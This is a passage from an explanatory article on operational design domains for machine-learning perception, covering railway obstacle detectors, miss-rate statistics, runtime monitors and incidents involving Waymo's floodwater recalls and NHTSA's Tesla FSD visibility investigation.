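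The method could compute the domain from the conditions at the time of recording, such as speed, light and rainfall. The result would be readable, but it would omit any condition missing from the list of parameters, so low sun on wet rails might be indistinguishable from any other dry afternoon. Adding measured image properties, such as contrast, blur and the height of a person in pixels, would bring the description closer to what the detector receives. But the method needs more data for each added parameter, and five parameters were enough to cause problems in the artificial tests.

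The railway must also decide what counts as a small difference. The method rescales every parameter, so the choice of units, such as km/h or m/s, doesn't matter, but the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale does. If light ranges from 1 to 100,000 lux and is rescaled linearly to between −1 and 1, night at 1 lux and dusk at 50 lux are only 0.001 apart, so a night record would bring dusk into the domain. On a logarithmic scale they are 0.68 apart. The aviation tests had similar problems, because the program treated bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°, and treated differences between the code numbers of previous advisories as distances.

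Even a good description of the images would measure only how unusual an image is, not how well the detector performs on it. A freshly painted station may look unusual without making people harder to detect, while dusk is familiar from the evening run but makes people hard to see. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) estimates the performance of object detectors directly. It trains a predictor on artificially altered conditions to estimate, from a single image, how the detector's hits and false alarms will change with the confidence threshold. A perception version of the kernel method would need a similar measure of performance alongside the affinity.

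### Dense data and safe operation

The computed domain shows where the records are dense, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, when comparing their method with EASA's objectives, that the affinity does not determine whether a condition is "intrinsically unsafe". Engineers have to establish separately how the affinity relates to any safety margin. The paper says the method could contribute to a safety case but does not claim that it meets the objectives.

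This limit arises because the program never uses the detector's output. If the railway replaced its detector with one that never reported anybody, the computed domain would stay the same. The records also come from a year when a driver was in charge, so a journey without an accident may show only that the driver was paying attention.

Developers can't always make the domain safer by listing every state in which the detector missed a person as an exclusion, because the algorithm doesn't allow the same state to be both an anchor and an exclusion. In the earlier example, the detector missed 20% of people at dusk, so dusk would appear on both lists. If the recorded states differed slightly, the program could run, but it would shrink the kernels around each miss and might remove dusk altogether. The algorithm can't represent a miss rate of 20%, which a safety engineer needs to know.

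Schultz and colleagues take the missing step of comparing density with measured errors. They used a kernel density estimate on tables of materials data and found that predictions were generally less accurate where training data were sparse. They could then choose the density below which a model's errors become unacceptable. A railway could do the same by grouping its test images by affinity and calculating each group's miss rate. But a density cut-off can remove only sparse regions, so it would not reveal that a detector fails at dusk every evening, because dusk is a dense region.

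The computed domain is also likely to exclude conditions that belong in it, because the conditions that matter most can be very rare. The railway in the earlier example expected to meet a person on the track eight times a year. Among millions of records of empty track, those eight would be isolated points with narrow kernels, so the next encounter could easily fall outside the computed domain. If the state vector did not include whether a person was present, the encounters would fall inside the domain, but only because the method could not distinguish them from empty track.

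Computing the domain from data also makes it harder to judge whether there are enough data. If a developer defines the domain from the data, the data cover it almost by definition, no matter which conditions are missing from them. Christensen and colleagues could see that the records left out more than a third of the VCAS domain only because other researchers had already defined that domain. EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative, but *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process that meets both demands, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) finds the same gap for completeness.

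The affinity is therefore more useful for checking an expert's domain than for replacing it. Low-affinity states inside the written limits show where to collect more data. The affinity can also help engineers choose test cases near the boundary, supplementing the categories that experts define by hand in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

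## How is a written domain compared with real-world data?

The affinity score shows where a railway has many records, but the number of records alone is not enough to confirm or refute a written domain. After the regional train has been in service for a while, its engineers can compare the declared conditions with the data in four ways.

| Comparison | Question for the regional train | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
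|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which declared conditions appear in the recordings? | The claim that the maker tested the whole domain | Whether the detector works in the conditions that appear |
| Exposure | How often does each condition occur in service? | The frequencies assumed in the hazard analysis | How well the detector copes with each condition |
| Performance by condition | What share of people does the detector miss in each condition? | The claim that the detector is good enough in a condition | Whether the miss rate is very low, unless there are many encounters |
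| Omissions | Which recorded conditions does the declaration leave out? | The claim that the list is complete | Whether anything else is missing |

Coverage depends on how engineers divide the domain. Three speed bands, two light levels and three visibility ranges make 18 combinations, so recordings of 15 of them give a coverage of 83%. If the engineers also separate dry windscreens from wet ones, the same recordings may cover only 22 of 36 combinations, or 61%. A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of the missing combinations, which might be impossible in practice or might include conditions that do occur, such as fog at dusk. A combination also counts as covered after a single recording, even if the detector missed a person in that recording.

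Omissions from the declaration are the hardest to find because a log contains only what somebody chose to record. One clue is a cluster of misses in conditions the declaration treats as easy. If 30 of 40 misses happen in clear daylight at moderate speed, the engineers should search those images for a property the declaration omits, such as low sun on wet rails.

### The same detector on two lines

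Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people in clear weather, 2% in rain and 10% in fog. The railway uses it on an inland line, then uses the same model on a foggier coastal line.

| Condition | Miss rate | Inland: share of encounters | Inland: contribution | Coast: share of encounters | Coast: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Rain | 2% | 8% | 0.16% | 20% | 0.40% |
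| Fog | 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 10% | 1.00% |
| All | – | 100% | 0.81% | 100% | 1.75% |

The overall miss rate more than doubles, and fog accounts for 57% of the misses on the coast compared with 25% inland. The coastal rate can't be calculated from the inland rate alone, as with the winter timetable described earlier. The engineer can reweight the three separate rates for any line whose weather is known. The weights should be shares of encounters with people, which may differ from shares of running time if fewer people walk along the track in the rain.

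Overall miss rates can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. If a competitor's detector misses 0.4% in clear weather, 1.5% in rain and 8% in fog, it is better than the first detector in all three conditions. But if the competitor tests it on the coast, its overall miss rate is 1.38%, which looks worse than the first detector's inland rate.

Reweighting assumes that a rate measured in one place holds in another. If inland fog usually leaves 140 m of visibility and sea fog leaves 60 m, the 10% miss rate doesn't apply on the coast, and the engineers need narrower classes. The rates are also uncertain. If the 10% comes from 5 misses in 50 encounters, the true rate in fog could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which puts the overall rate on the coast between about 1.2% and 2.9%. Further tests should be in fog, because more data from clear days would hardly narrow this range.

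### What a clean record can show

In rare conditions there may be no misses at all, simply because there are so few encounters. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true miss rate were higher than this limit, a record with no misses would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is about 10% with 30 encounters, 1% with 300, and 0.1% with 3,000. A single miss raises it to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the railway would then need about 470 encounters to support a limit of 1%.

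The railway in the earlier example expected eight encounters a year. If 2% of them happen in fog, collecting 300 encounters in fog would take almost 1,900 years. Accident-free service therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the system detects people in fog, and the railway has to stage encounters, for instance by placing mannequins on a closed track on foggy days.

### Frames and encounters

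Counting each video frame as a separate trial inflates n. At 40 km/h, the train takes 13.5 seconds to cover the last 150 m to a person, and a camera recording 25 frames a second takes about 340 pictures in that time. If the detector finds the person in all of them, the 3/n formula appears to give an upper limit below 1% from a single encounter.

The formula does not apply because successive frames are not independent. They show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so if the detector copes with one frame it will probably cope with the next. Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations the frames are worth:

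n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same encounter. Ten encounters with 340 frames each give 3,400 frames, but with ρ = 0.5 they provide only as much information as about 20 independent observations. If there are no misses, the engineers cannot estimate ρ from the data, so counting encounters is safer. They can count an encounter as a success if the system reports the person in several consecutive frames while the train can still stop.

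Encounters can also depend on each other, as when a team places the same mannequin in the same yard ten times in one afternoon. Engineers should split training and test data by whole journeys instead of single frames, as with the held-out records for the kernel method.

*RailGoerl24* (2025) presents a public set of railway images for training person detectors. *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set's 12,205 frames come from only 61 scenes. The set's 298 labelled bicycles come from two video sequences, one with a bicycle standing on the track and one with a bicycle lying on the rails. The effective sample size for judging how well a detector finds bicycles is therefore closer to 2 than to 298.

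### A driverless train between Hengelo and Enschede

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes how R2DATO, a project of the EU rail research partnership Europe's Rail, tested obstacle detection on a converted Dutch passenger train. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 automatic runs without passengers, mostly on the 8 km between Hengelo and Enschede. It covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, with a safety driver on board.

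The runs covered a narrow range of conditions. All took place in daylight and mostly in dry weather, with a few spells of light to moderate rain and no snow. The team deliberately left out degraded situations, such as equipment failures.

In separate tests with the train mostly standing still in a yard at Amersfoort, the team measured how far away the system consistently detected obstacles in daylight and good visibility. A stereo camera, which estimates distance from two images, detected people at up to 50 m, and a second set of sensors, which combined lidar with additional cameras, detected them at up to 70 m. For trains and buffer stops, the ranges were 70 m and 90 m. The tests always used a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest to represent a person, so the figures don't cover children, crouching workers or anyone in dark clothing.

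Only the stereo camera controlled the moving train, so 50 m is the range that matters for its speed. With the usual assumptions of a 2-second reaction time and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the detection-range formula gives

v = −1.4 + √(1.4² + 2 × 0.7 × 50) ≈ 7.1 m/s ≈ 25 km/h

Braakman and colleagues calculate 34 km/h by assuming a 1-second reaction time and full braking at 1.1 m/s². In their calculation, the train stops exactly at the obstacle, although the system was designed to stop 15 m before it. The next table includes that margin.

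| Assumptions | 50 m range | 70 m range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s and 0.7 m/s², stopping at the obstacle | 25 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 2 s and 0.7 m/s², stopping 15 m before it | 21 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 1 s and 1.1 m/s², stopping at the obstacle | 34 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 1 s and 1.1 m/s², stopping 15 m before it | 28 km/h | 36 km/h |

At the yard's speed limit of 20 km/h, the train can stop within the stereo camera's range under all these assumptions. In stations, where the limit is 40 km/h, it needs 68 m to stop even by the team's own figures, so the camera's range is too short at full speed. On the open line, the train ran at 80 km/h or more and would have needed at least 247 m. Braakman and colleagues suggest that the operator could consider a limit of 30 km/h outside the yards and stations, though this would reduce efficiency. The field data would contradict a domain that allowed unattended running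 at the line speed of 125 km/h, which on the team's own assumptions would require a range of about 580 m, nearly twelve times the measured one.

The 50 m limit depends on the camera as well as the software. Given this camera's resolution and field of view, a person 1.7 m tall appears about 46 pixels tall at 50 m. The regional train's camera has a longer focal length, so the same person appears that tall at almost 150 m. If size in pixels limits detection, the same network could detect people much further away with a different lens. Beyond 90 m, the lidar returned too few points to measure an object's position, even when the network could still recognise the object.

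Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the test runs, at least ten of which used a mannequin. For ten independent encounters without a miss, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 26%. At 20 km/h the train covers the last 50 m in 9 seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second, so ten runs produce about 900 frames. Counting each frame as an independent encounter would wrongly lower the limit to 0.3%. Even the 26% limit applies only to the conditions of the ten runs, which used the same kind of mannequin in dry daylight. The reported result also excludes early faults in connecting the subsystems, which forced the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles.

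The system raised false alarms for people standing behind the safety line near the platform edge, and for trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. A written domain for this detector should therefore mention curves beside other tracks, or the maker should improve how the system predicts the train's path.

### Simulated and real railways

Simulation could fill the gaps in such a trial, since engineers can generate fog, night and a person on the track at will. The R2DATO project also set out to generate synthetic sensor data in *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (2025), and its *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) combines such data with real recordings from the German and French railways. But a detector's miss rate in simulated fog is useful only if engineers know how it relates to the rate in real fog.

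Synthetic images differ systematically from real ones. *SynDRA Synthetic Dataset for Railway Applications*, which provides synthetic images, describes them as "still far from perfect" for this reason. *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection* (2025) studies methods for adapting a detector trained on synthetic or road data to real railways.

In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Talwar and colleagues with real and synthetic road scenes based on German and American maps. Detection became much worse when the training and test scenes differed in local features such as lane width, and these differences mattered more than visual realism. On a railway, track spacing or mast shape might have a similar effect, so making synthetic images look more realistic may not be the best remedy.

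Wild and colleagues therefore propose recording the actual line from a conventional train, building the simulation from those recordings, and adding dangerous events that a few recording runs are unlikely to capture, such as a car blocking a level crossing. This suits railways better than roads because a train's route is usually fixed and accessible before the system is approved. The paper sets out only a concept, so a railway that adopted it would still have to measure the gap itself.

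Training on real recordings doesn't transfer perfectly to other recordings either. Neumaier and colleagues further trained copies of a general-purpose detector, each on one of two railway collections, RailGoerl24 or OSDaR23 (from Hamburg), then tested the detectors on newer recordings from the German railway. The scores below are mean average precision, which combines missed detections, false alarms and box accuracy. A perfect detector scores 1.

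| Detector | People | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.345 | 0 |
| Trained further on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.027 |
| Trained further on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | – |

On held-out scenes from OSDaR23, the extra training raised the score for precisely placed boxes by 181%. On the new recordings, the same training made the detector worse at finding people and left it barely able to find trains, most of which were far away and in the dark. Neumaier and colleagues call the gains on the original collections "irrefutable evidence" that generic models are insufficient. The new recordings support this claim for trains, but for people they mainly show that testing on scenes from the same collection can greatly overstate how well a detector will do elsewhere.

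The detector's design dates from 2015, so newer detectors may score higher. But all three versions scored zero for people who cover fewer than 1,024 pixels. With the regional train's camera, that includes everyone more than about 115 m away.

These results provide a baseline for judging simulation. If a detector trained on simulated scenes scored 0.28 for people on the same new recordings, the simulated scenes would have been no worse for training than real footage from Hamburg. To check simulated tests, a railway could build a virtual copy of one yard and place a mannequin at the same points in both. If the detector found the virtual mannequin at 90 m and the real one at 50 m, the simulation would be too easy. It might still rank the conditions correctly, like the driving simulators discussed earlier, and could then show where real tests are most needed.

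### Waymo's extension to winter weather

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, claims in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars can handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and describes how it is adding snow to their operating domain. It first distinguishes kinds of winter conditions, such as falling snow, slush and ice. It then adapts the system, for example by making the car slow down on slippery roads, and tests it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Finally, it opens the service with rules about when cars may operate in each city.

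The order is sensible, and dividing "snow" into separate conditions makes it possible to measure performance in each, but the post gives no such measurements. Waymo claims "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, gathered over years, so some of them probably come from older versions of the system. If the true figure were 50,000 miles without a certain kind of serious failure, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates higher than one per 17,000 miles. Waymo also mentions over 100 million driverless miles, but these can't replace miles on ice.

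Waymo started its Denver service in September 2026. In late November, more than a year after the post, it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company therefore added Denver to its domain before it had finished testing in snow.

Field data revealed a weakness in a condition that Waymo already claimed to handle. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

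A miss rate would not have exposed this problem because the perception component detected the water. The failure was in what the system did next, so engineers need to compare both the detector's output and the whole system's behaviour with the domain.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it had already narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

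The narrower domain soon failed to keep cars out of floodwater. On 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped an empty car. According to Waymo's statement in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before any official flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect. A journalist told her newspaper, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that her ride got stuck in water three times the same day (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Part of the difficulty is that such cars, like people, struggle to judge how deep a puddle is, as Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026).

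That month Waymo paused its service in six southern cities. On 18 November, at least five of its cars stopped in flooded streets during heavy rain in San Francisco, according to the mayor. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. A fleet can operate in a city for years without recording such a day. On 23 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before expected storms arrived.

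Construction zones led to a larger restriction. In July, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers cars that may drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because they fail to recognise them. In November, three cars drove into such a zone, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Construction zones make up a small part of the freeway network, but the ban covered all of it until Waymo could show that it had corrected the problem.

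### Wrong labels and missing weather

To count the people a detector misses, engineers need to know where the people were. They usually rely on annotators who draw a box around everyone they see. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people, but 1% of the boxes contain signal posts that an annotator mistook for people. The detector correctly ignores the posts, but each one counts as a miss, so the measured miss rate is about 1.5%.

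Annotation errors are more dangerous when annotators overlook the same people as the detector. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the images and the detector misses 20 of them, mostly in dark clothing. If the annotators also missed 15 of those 20, the measured miss rate is 5 out of 985, or 0.5%, instead of 2%. A second annotator may overlook the same people. Mannequins avoid this problem because the team knows where it put them.

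Differences between annotation rules can make data unusable for a comparison. Neumaier and colleagues left the French railway's recordings out of their test because the annotators had followed a different scheme. In OSDaR23, they also ignored objects that were more than half hidden, which are hard to use for training, so the detector's score would not depend on whether it found a worker who was mostly behind a mast.

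Many recordings include no weather data, so engineers have to take the weather from the nearest station, which may be in sunshine while the track is in fog. Even a few mistakes matter on the inland line, where clear weather is 45 times as common as fog. If just 2% of the clear encounters are recorded as foggy, almost half of the "fog" group is really clear, and its miss rate appears to be 5.5% instead of 10%. In the R2DATO trial, an observer on board noted the weather for each run, which is better than using a distant station but can still miss a short shower. A visibility sensor on the train would measure visibility at each encounter.

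### Data only from where the system may run

A system in service collects data only in the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. If the railway forbids automatic running in fog on the coastal line, the observed miss rate there is

(0.70 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 2%) / 0.90 ≈ 0.83%

After a year of good results, a manager might lift the ban, and the rate would rise to 1.75%. Reweighting the service data cannot predict this increase because the data include no miss rate for fog. Waymo's pauses create the same problem. They are prudent, but each one removes a storm from the company's driving record, so the remaining miles look safer and provide less evidence about storms. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the vast majority of incidents with Waymo cars caused no injuries, but that finding covers only the conditions in which the company chose to drive.

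Safety drivers can bias the data even within the permitted domain. Suppose a test train encounters 100 people in the rain, and in 40 cases the driver brakes before the detector has to react. If the detector misses one of the other 60, its miss rate appears to be 1.7%, or 1% if each intervention is counted as a success. But the driver probably intervened in the hardest cases. If a replay of the recordings shows that the detector would have missed 8 of those 40 people, the true miss rate is 9%.

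Safety rules also affect what researchers can record. According to Neumaier and colleagues, the train used to record RailGoerl24 was reversing away from the people on the track. Single frames from the videos are still useful, but in sequence they show people getting smaller, whereas a detector in service has to handle people who appear larger as the train approaches.

A railway can avoid much of this bias by running the detector in the background while a driver controls the train, which engineers call shadow mode. The detector can then also be tested in fog, snow and darkness, where it is not yet allowed to drive, without anyone depending on its output. To check the detector's reports, the railway needs to save more than the moments when the driver brakes or disagrees with the detector, because those leave out the cases in which both overlooked somebody. It should also keep a random sample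 of ordinary running from every kind of weather and have annotators search it for people.

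## How does a deployed system recognise that it has left its domain, and how well has this worked?

Recordings tell engineers after a journey which conditions the train met. During the journey, the train itself has to notice when conditions no longer fit the written limits. A runtime monitor does this. For the limit of 150 m visibility, it has four jobs:

1. measure the visibility;
2. compare the measurement with the limit;
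3. decide whether the exit lasts long enough to matter;
4. warn the driver or start the fallback, such as slowing down.

Each step can fail on its own. Ice may cover the visibility meter, the limit may be wrong, the monitor may take too long to respond, or the warning may come too late for the driver to brake.

Suppose the monitor checks once a second and wrongly reports an exit in 1% of checks. It would raise about 36 false alarms in an hour's journey of 3,600 checks. If it acts only after three reports in a row, and its errors are independent, it would raise about one false alarm in 280 journeys. Waiting for the extra reports adds two seconds, in which a train at 80 km/h travels 44 m. But errors are not always independent, since a drop of water on the meter can spoil ten checks in a row.

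The monitor also needs a rule for when the train can rely on the detector again. If visibility hovers around 150 m, a single limit would switch the detector on and off every few seconds. The railway could require 200 m for a full minute before the detector is used again. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, discuss the same problem for aircraft and leave open whether a system should be allowed to reactivate a learned component at all after an exit. They also suggest several warning levels before the limit. If fog cuts visibility by 5 m per second, a first warning at 200 m comes ten seconds before the limit, which is how long the busy driver in the earlier example needed to take over.

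### Four things a monitor can check

| Monitor | What it checks | Example on the train | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External conditions | A declared condition, preferably with a separate sensor | Visibility, rainfall, speed | A condition nobody declared |
| Image quality | Properties of the picture, against fixed limits | Brightness, sharpness | A sharp picture of an unfamiliar scene |
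| Out-of-distribution input | Distance between the picture and the training data | An unusual combination of brightness and sharpness | A familiar scene in which the detector is weak |
| Model uncertainty | The detector's confidence, or disagreement between models | Five detectors with very different scores | An error that all the models share |

The last column includes two failures described earlier: the misses at dusk, which was familiar from every evening run, and the stop sign that all five detectors missed. A designer therefore has reason to combine monitors, but each one adds its own false alarms.

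### DLR's monitor for a landing air taxi

At DLR, Torens and colleagues combined the first three types to protect a neural network that detects people on the landing pad below an air taxi. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people. The researchers followed EASA's terminology and defined an operational domain for the aircraft and a narrower ODD for its detector.

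| Parameter | Aircraft | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera tilt | ±45° | ±10° |

The detector's limits come from the available training images and engineering judgement. The monitor checks speed and tilt by comparing sensor readings with these limits. Satellite navigation gives altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor calculates height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height, which it looks up on a stored map. Virtual fences also keep the drone over the airfield, where the background is uniform.

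A separate monitor examines each image for brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It can apply fixed limits to these four numbers, or compare them with the training images through the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the image's four values, μ contains their averages in the training data, and Σ describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. Including how they vary together helps detect unusual combinations. Suppose the distance uses only brightness and edges, and brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6, while an image 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges has a distance of 4.7. Separate limits on brightness and edges would treat the two images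 alike, although glare might have washed out the second.

A safety switch uses the network's output only if the flight conditions and the image both pass their checks. Torens and colleagues point out that a stricter distance cutoff rejects more images, which should make the remaining detections more reliable but leaves the aircraft without detection more often.

The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. They hand-labelled a random 587, which contained 684 objects to detect. On all the labelled images, the network's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51. When the team kept only images inside the limits for height, speed and tilt, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87, so the share of missed people fell from 49% to 13%.

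That is good evidence that the limits separate easy images from hard ones. But the size of the gain depends on how often the aircraft leaves the ODD, and the team deliberately flew at 80 m, at 15 m/s and with the camera tilted by 45°. An air taxi that seldom left the ODD would gain much less. The paper also doesn't report how often the monitor was wrong about an exit. A 13% miss rate is high for a landing pad, even if some of the misses were people whom the network detected but boxed inaccurately.

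For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so all its flight conditions were within limits and only the image could reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on other flights, but the edge measure was much lower. Its highest value with tape was 0.01 and its lowest value on the comparison flights was 0.1, so any cut-off between the two would have separated the images perfectly. However, the test covered only one severe fault on one flight over one airfield. A light smear would lie closer to the normal range, and fresh snow has few edges even through a clean lens.

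Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows the number of rejections in the last 30 seconds, which helps the pilot distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting one. The pilot can also look at the camera picture.

### Naming the conditions in a picture

DLR's four image numbers are quick to compute, but a system cannot use them to tell a driver that the lane markings have worn away. Vision-language models, which give text answers to written questions about an image, might make this possible. An engineer could then add a condition to the ODD by adding a line to the prompt, without training a new network.

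*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 232 road conditions with ten photographs each, covering road markings, signs, scenery, weather and circumstances such as illegible signs. The best prompt divided the work among five "experts", one for each category, and made each reason through set criteria before answering. With GPT-4o, it found the labelled condition in 73% of images, up from 40% when the researchers supplied a single list of all 232 names. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered the figure to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first lowered it to 22%, because a mistake about the road carried over into the rest.

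| Model | All conditions | Weather | Precision on street scenes | Recall on street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.922 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.914 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.937 |

The last two columns come from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes with far fewer and more common categories, which explains the higher recall. The researchers could count false reports only on these scenes, because each image in the 232-condition test had a single label and they could not penalise a model for naming absent conditions. Most of the images in that test also showed daytime scenes.

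Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a monitor that works alone on board, since the system could switch on where it is unsafe if the monitor misses a condition. They consider the models useful offline, such as for checking a route before anyone drives it, with people correcting the errors. The best prompt also used about 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) per image and required submitting each image five times, which is slow and expensive for a moving vehicle. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may do better, but they would still need a test that counts false alarms in bad weather.

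PROWL, a method from Fraunhofer IKS, searches images for unfamiliar objects rather than naming conditions. Developers list the kinds of object that belong to the domain, and PROWL stores typical features of each, called prototypes, taken from a general-purpose vision network. In operation, it marks regions that resemble none of the prototypes. It might flag a sofa on a railway track even if developers never gave it a picture of one. If fog hid the sofa, PROWL would have nothing to flag, so it cannot replace a visibility meter.

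### Missed exits and needless stops

Ünal and colleagues note that falsely detecting an ODD exit is also dangerous, because the car may stop or hand over control in dense traffic.

Suppose the regional train makes 1,000 journeys a month and actually leaves its domain on 20 of them. The railway can make the monitor strict or lenient.

| Setting | Exits recognised | Exits missed | Needless stops | Share of stops that were justified |
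|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Lenient | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% |

The strict setting stops the train needlessly on only 5% of the other 980 journeys, but because real exits are so rare, nearly three-quarters of its stops are needless. It avoids five missed exits but causes 44 more needless stops, so the railway should choose it if it considers one missed exit worse than about nine needless stops.

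The strict setting loses part of its advantage if drivers stop taking its warnings seriously. A milder fallback helps, because slowing to 25 km/h disrupts the railway less than stopping, so it can tolerate more false alarms. A more accurate measurement is better still because it reduces both kinds of error.

### When the monitor and the detector share a camera

Suppose poor visibility causes the detector to miss one person in 100, and the monitor overlooks one in 20 exits from the domain. If the two failures were independent, the detector would miss a person without a warning once in 2,000 encounters. But if the monitor fails in half of the cases in which the detector fails, this happens once in 200 encounters, ten times as often.

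When a detector and its monitor share a camera, they are likely to fail together. Airborne dust can hide a distant person and leave a smooth grey image that looks much like an empty track under a cloudy sky. The detector then misses the person, and the monitor may not flag the image.

A monitor can sometimes work even when it shares a camera with the perception system it checks. In the DLR test, the tape ruined the image in a way that was easy to measure from the image itself. The dangerous cases are damaged images that still look ordinary. For these, the train needs information from another source, such as a visibility meter or a radar that detects an object where the camera shows none. Low sun requires no extra sensor, because a computer can calculate from the time, position and heading whether the sun is in front of the train.

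The monitors' equipment also has to be independent of the detector's. DLR's drone measured height and speed with separate flight sensors, but the detector and the monitors ran on the same onboard computer. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that certification would require independent hardware.

### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, it introduced a runtime monitor called the "degradation detection system", which should detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver. The US regulator NHTSA has been examining whether this monitor works.

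| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla with FSD engaged is involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the monitor |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests for information |
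| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla more time for part of its reply |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and four crashes. In each crash, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

By March 2026 the number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury in total. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*), but the analysis is not a finding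 that a defect exists.

In 2024 NHTSA suspected that the system's engineering controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it suspected, more specifically, that the system failed to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which is the monitor's function.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the driver got no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies also included further crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was missing or late. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects the updated monitor has the same weakness as the original.

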